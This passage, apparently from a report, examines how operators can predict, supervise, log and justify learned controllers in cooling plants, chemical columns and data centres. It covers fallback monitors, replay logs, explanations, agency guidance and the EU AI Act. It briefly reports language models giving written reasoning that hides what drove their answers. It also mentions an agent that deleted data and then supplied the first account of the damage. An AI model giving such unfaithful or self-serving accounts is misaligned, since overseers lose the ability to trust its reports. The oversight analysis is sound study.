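Better evidence of savings comes from a trial that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, which supplies building management systems. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learned agent on the chiller plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each test lasted three months. The agent and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily, and the researchers compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

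The agent used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it kept to the comfort and safety limits about as well as the conventional controller. Trane had tuned that controller beforehand, so the savings might be larger in a typical building. The savings were smallest in hot weather with heavy loads, when equipment runs near full capacity and there are few control options.

The agent was non-deterministic by design. At each step, ten neural networks predicted the power use of up to 100,000 possible actions. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the ten predictions for an action and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. The agent usually chose the action with the lowest $\mu + \sigma$, which penalises uncertainty. In 5% of decisions it explored by choosing at random, with more weight on actions with a low $\mu - \sigma$, so that it tried more actions whose power use was uncertain.

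Suppose the networks predict 500 kW for one action, with a standard deviation of 5 kW, and 490 kW for another, with a standard deviation of 20 kW. The agent normally adds the standard deviation to each prediction and picks the lower total, so it would choose the first action (505 kW against 510 kW). When exploring, it subtracts the standard deviation instead, so it would choose the second (470 kW against 495 kW). With a decision every five minutes, an operator could expect about 14 exploratory decisions a day, and nothing in the weather or the building would explain them.

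Given the same logged reading again, the agent might not repeat even an ordinary decision, because it generated its list of possible actions partly at random. The researchers also retrained the networks every day, so operators supervised a slightly different agent each day.

Random exploration made the agent's individual actions harder to predict, but it let the agent learn what those actions did. Trane's controller was fully deterministic and had kept many settings constant, so its records contained little information about what would happen if those settings changed. Networks trained on these records learned to predict energy use from the conditions alone. Luo and colleagues eventually trained only on the agent's own data, although they had about ten times as much from Trane's controller.

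The researchers had the agent minimise energy use over a fixed period ahead, partly because facility managers found this easier to understand than the usual method, which gives gradually less weight to later energy use. The agent also had to obey 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting conditions, such as water temperature. The managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable but had never had to list every unacceptable one in advance. Some combinations of limits left the agent with no permitted action. Others forbade things that the conventional controller was already doing, and Trane helped to relax them.

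Trane's controller was in charge by default, and an operator had to flip a switch to let the agent take over. Control returned automatically to the conventional rules if the agent broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. Trane or the researchers could also switch the agent off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, and only a person could switch it back on.

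*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the work by Luo and colleagues as two live field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm is similar to Google's. Operators face much the same problem whether or not a system counts as reinforcement learning, because the settings come from neural networks fitted to data.

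### A distillation column under reinforcement learning

The evidence for the best-known case in chemical production comes from the vendor and its customer. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, announced with the chemical company JSR that a reinforcement-learning controller had run a distillation column for 35 days. The column separates two substances with similar boiling points. The controller had to keep the product within specification and the liquid at the right level, while using as much waste heat as possible. Operators had previously set the valves by hand because conventional automatic control could not handle disturbances such as sudden rain or snow.

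The companies first trained the controller on a simulator. They then checked its decisions against past operating data and live readings, and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. They connected it to the valves only after these checks. They kept the plant's interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold, and planned what staff would do if the AI malfunctioned. The veterans' approval shows that the instructions looked reasonable to experts, but not that the experts could have predicted them.

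Yokogawa (2023) later announced that the plant's owner, by then called ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of use. Yokogawa reported no problems while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and said the plant used 40% less steam than under manual control. The same control model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. That stability may matter to operators as much as the steam savings, because what they learn about an unchanged model in winter is more likely to hold in summer than what they learn about one retrained every day.

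A trouble-free year is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If serious failures occur at random at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing none in time $T$ is

$$e^{-\lambda T}.$$

The probability of seeing no failures in time $T$ is still 5% when the failure rate $\lambda$ is $3/T$. A year without failures is compatible with a rate of up to about three a year, and the original 35 days without failures are compatible with up to about one every 12 days. To support a claim of less than one failure in ten years, Yokogawa would need 30 years without a failure, or one such year on each of 30 similar columns.

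### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

The same algorithm has since been applied to a larger process. In 2025, Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco announced that several learned agents were controlling acid gas removal at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Engineer Live reported preliminary savings of 10–15% in steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% in power. Operators reported a steadier process and far fewer manual interventions. These figures come from the project itself, and Hydrocarbon Engineering noted that a detailed evaluation was still under way.

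In data centres, learned controllers now also manage liquid cooling for AI chips, whose power use can jump from idle to full within seconds. A conventional controller responds only once the coolant warms, which takes three to five minutes. Phaidra (2026), which sells AI for cooling, says its agent reads the chips' power draw instead and responds in under ten seconds. In its tests, this reduced temperature overshoots by 75–80% compared with a well-tuned conventional controller. A large improvement is plausible because delay limits how well a control loop can work. Phaidra is extending the agents across the liquid-cooled data centres of CoreWeave, a computing provider.

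In other recent projects, the systems only advise staff. In October 2026, Aligned Data Centers adopted another Phaidra product as a read-only layer that spots irregularities and guides staff (Salivio, 2026). The chemical company Evonik put AI-based models into live operation at plants in Germany and Belgium, and its published method has operators review each recommendation before acting. Chemical Processing reports that steam use in one process fell by an average of 6% after operators began using the models. However, Evonik is also developing automatic transfer of the results to the control system. In Singapore, Evonik and Imubit (2026) are testing a different system "before any consideration of further progression". Emerson (2026) designed its new AI agents for power and water plants to recommend actions and leave command with the operators.

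Surveys suggest that most data-centre operators would not let AI control their equipment. Donnellan and colleagues asked operators which decisions they would leave to an adequately trained AI. Of the 613 who answered in 2026, 71% would let it analyse sensor data or alarms, but only 31% would let it control equipment settings, such as cooling set points within fixed ranges. The figure for equipment settings was 35% a year earlier, but a four-point difference between samples of this size could easily be chance. Only 16% would allow automatic configuration changes to mechanical and electrical equipment. These answers measure willingness, and actual use may well be lower.

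Figures on actual use are hard to interpret. In Deloitte's *AI in manufacturing*, 18% of participants reported using "Physical AI / closed-loop systems", but that category can include robots as well as process controllers. The equipment maker Schneider Electric told IT Brief UK that organisations already report operating at "70% autonomy". A plant running on conventional automatic loops could report a high figure without any learned component, so the claim is weak evidence of AI acting without approval.

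Timo Lindfors, who heads the network business of the IT supplier Advania, told the Finnish outlet ETN that he knew of no industrial site in Finland where AI changed the network without human approval. He was talking about the networks that connect production equipment, not about valves or set points. Lindfors expects companies to start with tasks whose effects they can contain, require a plan for undoing each change, and widen the limits as the system proves reliable.

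### Operating envelopes and the Simplex design

Lindfors's first step is an operating envelope, the fixed limits within which a controller's commands can take effect. The simplest kind rejects any command outside a permitted range, such as a chilled-water target above 9 °C. Such a limit may not be enough, because a series of permitted commands can still put a plant in a dangerous state.

A stricter approach adds a second controller, simple enough for engineers to verify, and a monitor that switches between the two controllers, activating the verified one before the plant reaches a limit. Engineers then do not have to trust the high-performance controller. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed this arrangement, called Simplex, in the 1990s. Aerospace engineers usually call the general approach runtime assurance.

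The engineers first work out the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the plant within its limits. At each check, the monitor determines whether any action by the learned component before the next check could take the plant out of that region. If so, the fallback takes over while the plant is still inside it; otherwise, the learned component stays in control. A plant that starts inside the region therefore never leaves it.

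Suppose the water in the cooling plant must stay below a limit $L$ of 9 °C. The optimiser can warm it by at most $r = 0.1$ °C per minute, the monitor checks every $\Delta = 5$ minutes, and the fallback needs $d = 10$ minutes to stop the warming. The monitor has to switch at

$$L - r(\Delta + d) = 9 - 0.1 \times 15 = 7.5\ \text{°C}.$$

Checking every minute would raise the threshold to 7.9 °C and give the optimiser more room.

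The guarantee holds however the optimiser chooses its targets, even if it explores at random, changes overnight or responds differently to two similar afternoons. The operator can't predict whether the next target will be 6.8 °C or 7.3 °C, but can predict that the water will stay below 9 °C, which may be the only prediction the operator needs for safety.

Even within the envelope, an optimiser that gets stuck at 6 °C could waste electricity for months without coming near the limit. The envelope also prevents the optimiser from using the range between 7.5 °C and 9 °C, where some of the largest savings may lie.

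The cooling systems at Google and in Trane's buildings have similar parts but offer a weaker guarantee. They check commands in advance, but they fall back automatically only after the AI has broken a limit. Trane's rules were not a verified fallback either. Luo and colleagues found that the conventional controller also broke some of the limits on conditions, partly because the listed limits were too tight.

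### What an envelope depends on

A monitor can enforce a limit only if engineers can state it and sensors can measure it. Trane's managers needed repeated attempts to state the limits for a plant they knew well. Measurement caused a problem at another point: at one site, the sensors inside a chiller read 2 °F (1.1 °C) higher than the main sensor that the temperature limit applied to. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47 °F when the limit was 45 °F, because the main sensor would then show exactly 45 °F.

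The agent's target was correct according to the main sensor, but an operator who saw a target above the limit could reasonably have suspected a fault. If a technician had corrected the chiller's sensor, the same target would have produced water 2 °F too warm until the agent learned the new relation between target and water temperature. A monitor also has to allow for errors in its own sensor. If that sensor might read 1.1 °C too low, the threshold in the 9 °C example drops from 7.5 °C to 6.4 °C, which leaves the optimiser very little room.

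Some limits are much harder to measure than a temperature. A monitor that kept a car away from pedestrians would have to locate them and predict their paths, which the software in Tempe failed to do. If the monitor relies on the same classifier as the driving system, both can fail at the same moment.

The fallback also has to be able to take over safely from whatever state the learned component leaves the plant in. In a building, the old rules can usually take over. At JSR's column, conventional control had never worked, so the fallback was a skilled person operating the valves or a shutdown. JSR gave the ageing of its experienced staff as one reason for trying AI. If operators lost skills they no longer used, as Bainbridge described, the fallback would weaken. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) raises a similar concern about data-centre staff.

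A learned controller that performs well can also weaken its fallback. Phaidra points out that steadier temperatures allow data centres to run their cooling water warmer, which saves energy. Suppose chips must not exceed 45 °C and the conventional controller overshoots by 8 °C when the load jumps. Staff would then keep the normal temperature at 37 °C. An agent that cuts the overshoot to 2 °C would let them raise it to 43 °C. But if the agent failed just as the load jumped, the conventional controller would take over and the temperature would reach 51 °C. To preserve the margin the fallback needs, engineers have to set the envelope by what the fallback can handle.

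A takeover by the fallback controller can surprise the operator even when it works. It happens without the operator's instruction, probably when something else is already going wrong, and it changes how the plant responds. An operator who doesn't notice the switch may make a mode error, such as adjusting a target that the fallback does not use. A gradual transfer makes the change less abrupt, but the fallback then needs longer to take full effect, so the monitor has to switch earlier.

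A display could show how close the plant is to a takeover, for instance that the water is at 7.3 °C and the fallback will act at 7.5 °C. This would give the operator something definite to predict, but it might also add to their workload, as displays of the safe flight envelope did for pilots in Trujillo and Gregory's experiment.

A plant may also take time to settle after control switches from one controller to the other. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after every handover from their analysis so that one controller's effects would not be counted in the other's results. If a monitor returned control to the learned component as soon as readings looked normal, control could keep switching back and forth. Trane's rule that only a person could restore AI control prevented this and ensured that someone knew which controller was running.

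Gamble and Gao, Luo and colleagues, and Yokogawa do not report how often the fallback took over in normal service. This matters because operators who rarely see a takeover have little chance to learn to recognise one. Luo and colleagues alternated the controllers daily for their comparison, which gave the staff regular practice at handovers and kept the conventional rules in working order. A plant could get some of the same benefit by running on its fallback for one day a month. If the learned controller normally saves 9% of the energy, this would reduce the saving by about 0.3 percentage points.

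## Justifying decisions: explanations, logs and official requirements

An operating envelope can keep the cooling plant's water below 9 °C, but it does not show why the optimiser chose a particular target within that limit, and someone may have to justify that choice. Suppose the optimiser raises the chilled-water target to 8.8 °C at 2 p.m., when it is 33 °C outside. The operator sees the new target and leaves it unchanged. By 4 p.m. a top-floor laboratory is too warm, and a week's samples have spoiled.

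The next morning the building's owner asks the operator what happened, why the optimiser raised the target, and whether it was reasonable to leave the optimiser in charge. A good log shows what happened. To find out why, an engineer has to experiment on the optimiser or use a method that explains its outputs. Whether the operator was right to rely on it depends on what the operator could know at two o'clock, such as how the optimiser had performed on similar afternoons and what the screen showed.

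Answering one of these questions may not help with the others. The owner might learn the exact cause and still find the operator blameless, because nobody in the control room could have known it. In Tempe, investigators reconstructed the software's changing labels to a tenth of a second, but they faulted the operator for not watching the road.

### Why a replay can fail

An engineer would probably begin with a replay. The log holds the sensor readings from two o'clock, the model version and the target of 8.8 °C. The engineer feeds the same readings into the same version and gets 7.3 °C.

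The optimiser in this example is not random. It also fetches a weather forecast from an outside service, and with these sensor readings its target works out as

$$T = 7 + 0.3\,(36 - F),$$

where $F$ is the day's forecast peak in °C. At two o'clock the service was still giving a peak of 30 °C, which produced the target of 8.8 °C. The temperature later reached 35 °C and the service replaced its forecast with the measured figure, so the replay gives 7.3 °C. The log was accurate, but nobody had thought of the forecast as an input. An engineer who didn't know about it could easily conclude that the optimiser was non-deterministic.

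AI agents make this problem worse because they fetch much of their input themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, gives three reasons why an agent may act differently on prompts that look identical. The model may involve chance, the surrounding text it takes into account may differ, or the agent's environment may have changed.

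For a reliable replay, the log has to cover more than sensor readings and a version number:

| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every input at full precision, including answers from outside services and tools | The replay uses a newer forecast or a rounded reading |
| Stored memory, earlier messages and any settings learned in operation | The component starts from a different state |
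| A digital fingerprint of the model file, with its instructions and settings | The vendor changes the model but keeps the version name |
| The state of the random number generator | The replay makes a new random draw |
| Hardware, software versions and, unless the software is batch-invariant, the whole batch of requests | Rounding differs |
| The limits, switches and manual overrides in force | The log shows what the optimiser requested but not what reached the valves |

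If only the random state is missing, the engineer can still rerun the decision many times. Suppose the optimiser chooses 8.8 °C in 1% of runs. A single replay will almost certainly miss it, but 100 replays have a 63% chance of producing it at least once ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). If it appeared, the owner would know that the target was a rare but normal output of the component, but not whether chance or a missing input produced it that afternoon.

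Complete logs can become very large. If an agent adds 500 tokens to its context at each of 200 steps, it ends with 100,000 tokens. A log that records the whole context at every step holds about 10 million tokens, nearly all of them repeats. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that such repetition makes it hard to extract useful information, and they recommend storage methods that save space without losing anything critical.

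They also describe a payment-approval system with separate agents for planning, retrieving information and carrying out the decision. Each agent's log covers only its own part, so when a payment goes wrong, nobody can easily tell which agent caused the error. The agencies recommend keeping one audit log of all exchanges between agents, preventing agents from writing to the logs, and having a person review any request to delete the logs. After the Replit deletion, by contrast, Lemkin's first account of the damage came from the agent that had caused it.

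A technically complete log may still leave out what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs concentrate on inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors, while many serious failures come from confusion about who was supposed to do what. It proposes recording when authority changes hands, when a person checks an output and who owns the final decision. In the cooling plant, such a record would show whether the operator considered and accepted the 8.8 °C target or never looked at it. The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and a Canadian case about an airline's chatbot, but it does not test whether the extra records help investigators.

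### Plausible and faithful explanations

Even a perfect replay of a decision does not explain it. To explain it, engineers usually use post-hoc methods, which analyse a component after training. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. A local explanation covers one decision, for example by highlighting the parts of a camera image that influenced it. A global explanation describes the component's general behaviour, using either a simpler model that imitates the component or selected recordings of it in operation.

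An explanation is plausible if it fits what people already believe, and faithful if it correctly describes what the component computed. Suppose an optimiser has learned to set its target from the clock alone, because heat always peaked in mid-afternoon in its training data. Engineers train a small decision tree to imitate it using only the outdoor temperature, and the tree matches 95% of its targets. The tree's rules suggest that the optimiser lowers the target because it is hot outside. This explanation is plausible but not faithful, and an operator would probably accept it until the optimiser lowered the target on a cold afternoon.

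An engineer could expose the error by changing the outdoor temperature in a logged input while keeping the time the same. If the target stays the same, the explanation is wrong. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US expert report, recommends tests like this, in which engineers change image backgrounds or other inputs that should be irrelevant. It cites a system for telling bears from dogs that relied heavily on snow in the background.

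Changing one input at a time can also mislead. Suppose the optimiser lowers its target if either of two sensors reads above 30 °C, and both read 32 °C. Lowering either reading alone changes nothing, so this test gives both sensors an importance of zero, although together they determined the result. Another common method, Shapley values, adds the readings in every possible order and averages the effect of each. Here the first reading added always has the full effect and the second has none, so each sensor gets

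$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Both results are correct. The zeros mean that repairing only one sensor would not have changed the target, and the halves are each sensor's share of the credit. An owner who receives only a chart of "importance" can't tell which of the two it shows.

Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, which makes unfaithful explanations especially convincing. In a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues gave two models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their written reasoning supported the wrong answer without mentioning the pattern. Those models are long obsolete, but the experiment shows why written reasoning needs testing against changed inputs before anyone uses it as a record of what caused an answer.

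Non-determinism also makes decisions harder to explain. If the same logged input gives 7.0 °C on one run and 7.4 °C on the next, nothing in the input explains the difference. An engineer cannot attribute the 7.4 °C target to the weather alone, because the same weather also produced 7.0 °C. The engineer can truthfully tell the owner only that the optimiser scored the two targets almost equally, and that chance or rounding determined which one it chose.

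### Whether explanations help people stop an agent

An explanation is most useful to a supervisor before something goes wrong. Menkes and colleagues studied a person who watches an agent and can take over for a fixed period, but incurs a penalty for doing so. Suppose the penalty is 2 points, and taking over prevents a loss of 10 if the agent is about to make a mistake. The person should then take over whenever the probability of a mistake is above 20%. An explanation that raises the person's estimate from 10% to 30% changes the right decision, while one that raises it from 30% to 90% only makes the person more confident about taking over.

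They focused on global explanations because a person may not have time to read a local one before deciding whether to intervene. Their agent drove a simulated car on a four-lane highway. It drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it followed a crude policy that only accelerated or only slowed down. Participants learned about the agent from a summary of five recorded episodes.

To choose the episodes, the researchers used a computer model as a stand-in for the viewer. They trained the model on the situations $s$ and actions $a$ in a candidate summary, then scored how well it predicted the agent's actions in a separate set of recordings $\tilde D$:

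$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{|\tilde D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in \tilde D}\log P(a \mid s).$$

A search program combined and replaced episodes to find summaries with high scores. The 160 participants saw either a high-scoring or a low-scoring summary. For each of ten pairs of paused scenes, they then chose the scene in which they would take over. The researchers analysed only the five pairs that had a right answer. People who had seen the high-scoring summary did better (p = 0.02).

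The result suggests that the choice of examples matters. It does not show that a summary is better than none, because every participant saw one. The task was also easier than supervision. Participants knew they had to pick one scene from each pair, whereas an operator has to notice that something is wrong. The agent also failed in one clearly visible place, and people learned simple error boundaries like this best in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game.

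In an earlier pilot study, participants had to identify the agent from a summary. If the summary contained a collision, they tended to pick an agent that collided, even when its speed and lane changes did not match the summary. Including a rare crash may therefore teach people to expect crashes and overlook the agent's usual behaviour. The method also assumes that the agent does not change, so operators of a component retrained every night would constantly need new summaries.

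Explanations of single recommendations have a weaker record. In a 2021 study by Bansal and others, cited by Menkes and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations made no significant difference. Most such experiments involve single decisions by people with little practice, so they may underestimate what a trained operator could learn from months of good explanations. But their results agree with the restaurant-review experiment, in which heatmaps made a program seem more predictable without improving participants' predictions.

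An owner therefore can't treat an on-screen explanation as proof that the operator could foresee the optimiser's mistakes. To show that, the owner would have to test whether operators who see the explanation predict the targets better than operators who don't.

### What security agencies advise

Operators need rules before researchers have run all the experiments, and official guidance provides those rules. The guidance reflects the judgement of specialists who see many systems and incidents, some of them confidential. It is good evidence of what experts worry about, but it rarely contains data on how often the problems occur.

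In December 2025 guidance, CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies list drift among the risks of AI in industrial control. They also warn that staff who can't follow a model's decisions will find it harder to correct errors and take longer to restore the plant. False alarms may shut down equipment unnecessarily and distract operators, who may then make mistakes.

The agencies are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. They cite poor reliability, including the models' tendency to invent plausible but false information. Making a model's output perfectly repeatable would not meet this objection, because run-to-run variation is a separate problem. A more accurate model could meet it, but the plant's owner would have to show that the model is accurate in the relevant emergencies.

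In their guidance, the agencies encourage operators to ask for documentation of how an AI reached its output and to explore models that people can interpret. But they also note that the available tools mainly help developers understand a model, and that it is unclear whether those tools would be adequate for industrial plants. The experiments on explanations give good reason to doubt that they would be.

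More practically, the agencies suggest training staff to check the AI's output against something independent, such as another sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. An operator who measures the temperature in the top-floor laboratory can learn that the target is too high without knowing why the optimiser chose it. This works only if the plant changes slowly enough for the operator to act on the result. The agencies urge caution when an AI directly controls equipment, because problems can escalate before anyone notices.

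The May 2026 guidance on AI agents is more restrictive. The six issuing agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to critical systems. They want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. Until testing methods improve, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise reversible actions and containment over efficiency. They also recommend using STPA to analyse the whole system of people, agents and tools.

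The agencies accept that people will often be unable to predict or explain what an agent does, and their advice is meant to limit the consequences. The advice also rules out many of the uses that make agents attractive, and the agencies do not estimate how much an organisation would lose as a result.

### Certifying a component without a full specification

Certification is usually much of the justification for relying on a machine. With conventional software, engineers write down what each part must do and check that it does. The National Academies report explains that this does not work for learned components because their specification is, in effect, a set of training examples, which cannot cover every combination of inputs. Mathematical proofs cover only narrow properties and do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

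The report concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their training gives too little weight to rare events. Suppose a pump has failed on 1% of the cooling plant's afternoons. If the optimiser is right on 99.9% of ordinary afternoons but only half of those with a failed pump, its overall accuracy is

$$0.99 \times 0.999 + 0.01 \times 0.5 \approx 99.4\%.$$

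It would pass a test that required 99% accuracy, even though it fails half the time when the operator most needs it to work.

The National Academies' experts propose dividing the expected conditions into scenarios and setting an accuracy requirement for each one. A separate team would collect the test data. Each component would also report how uncertain it is, and engineers would check that outputs with a stated probability of 99% are right 99% of the time. Operators would then know how far to trust an output in a given scenario, even though they still could not predict it.

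These measures can't remove every doubt before the component goes into service. A detector for unfamiliar inputs has to learn from examples, and engineers can't know whether those examples resemble the ones it will meet in use. The experts also want systems in changing surroundings to keep collecting new cases and retraining on them. Safety engineers and supervisors could disagree about this, because supervisors may have to relearn how the component behaves after each update.

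The report recommends that a system act cautiously when it is uncertain, but this too can surprise people. If a car's cameras cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and approach until they can. A passenger who sees an empty road will not understand why the car is slowing unless a display shows that the car is checking something.

Aviation regulators have long experience certifying automation and have moved carefully with AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap on AI safety distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in operation. Testers can examine a system of the first kind as a fixed object, which they could not do with the adaptive controllers in the X-15 and the NF-15B.

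European aviation keeps its own approval system. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU AI Act, requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. Manufacturers will therefore meet most of these requirements through aviation law, once the Commission has added them.

### The EU AI Act

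The EU AI Act makes some of this advice legally binding for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, in road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Three of the Act's articles are directly relevant to the building owner's questions.

| Article | Main duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life | Whether the log holds enough for a replay |
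| 13, transparency | Users must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately | Whether an explanation is faithful |
| 14, human oversight | People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use | Whether a particular operator can predict it |

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, the log must help people identify risks, monitor the system and detect substantial modifications. The article gives a detailed minimum list of contents only for certain biometric systems. A company could therefore log every target the optimiser set but omit the forecast, though it would have to argue that the system was still traceable. Organisations that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company compliance guide. A plant that wants to detect seasonal drift would need to keep them longer, because six months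 is too short to compare one August with the next.

The definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the provider did not plan in its original assessment. Retraining that the provider planned from the start may fall outside it, even if the component then behaves differently every month, which can confuse operators as much as an unplanned change would.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this last requirement for putting the burden on providers, when much of the bias comes from the setting in which people work. Parasuraman and colleagues'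 finding that complacency depends on competing tasks supports the criticism, because a provider can warn operators about complacency but can't control how many other screens they have to watch.

None of these duties applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The law postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act itself, including infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. New units of an existing model will also be exempt if the design is unchanged.

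The cooling optimiser may never face these duties. In the same law, the European Union narrowed the definition of a safety component, so a system that only optimises performance no longer counts as having a safety function. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a system still qualifies as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The same software would therefore probably be outside the rules if it saved electricity in an office block, but might be inside them if it cooled an operating theatre. Machinery has also moved to its own regulation, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by August 2028.

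### Whether people can explain themselves

Some people object that these demands hold machines to a standard that no human operator meets. In the air traffic trials, some controllers and trainees described their own habits wrongly, which supports this objection. An operator who had overridden the optimiser on a hunch might likewise have given the owner a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

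The usual reply is that people rely on controllers and pilots because of the testing and oversight they undergo, not because of their explanations. An instructor has watched them handle practice emergencies, an examiner has licensed them for particular work, and an employer or regulator can remove them from it. Colleagues with the same training can judge what a competent person would have done with the same information. Comparable procedures for learned components are far less settled. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners caution that controls designed for people do not always work for AI agents.

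This reply is persuasive, but it weakens both the objection and the case for explanations. If training and testing are enough to justify relying on a person who can't explain every decision, comparable evidence should be enough for a machine. Engineers can also put a copy of a component through thousands of simulated emergencies, which no examiner could do with a pilot. But the evidence has to stay current, because a component that the vendor retrains every night may change more in a month than we expect a licensed pilot to.

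Copies of a component also share their weaknesses. Suppose 100 plants face the same rare event, and each has an operator with an independent 1% chance of mishandling it. On average one plant fails, and it is almost impossible for all 100 to fail together. If the plants instead run identical optimisers, and there is a 1% chance that the event triggers a design flaw, the average is still one failure, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail together. The optimiser would therefore need a stricter licence than one operator does, or a fallback that does not share the flaw.

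Someone must also remain responsible. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons, as a combination of understanding, the ability to intervene and traceable responsibility. They acknowledge that the term has no agreed precise definition. They argue that responsibility is clearer when people can show that they met reasonable duties of control at the critical moment.

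By that standard, the operator's case depends largely on what the screen showed. The operator could have overridden the target of 8.8 °C at any time that afternoon. If the screen showed the forecast peak of 30 °C beside the outdoor reading of 33 °C, the operator could have seen that the forecast was already wrong without understanding the neural network. If it showed only the target, which was within its normal limits, the owner should put the question to the screen's designer.
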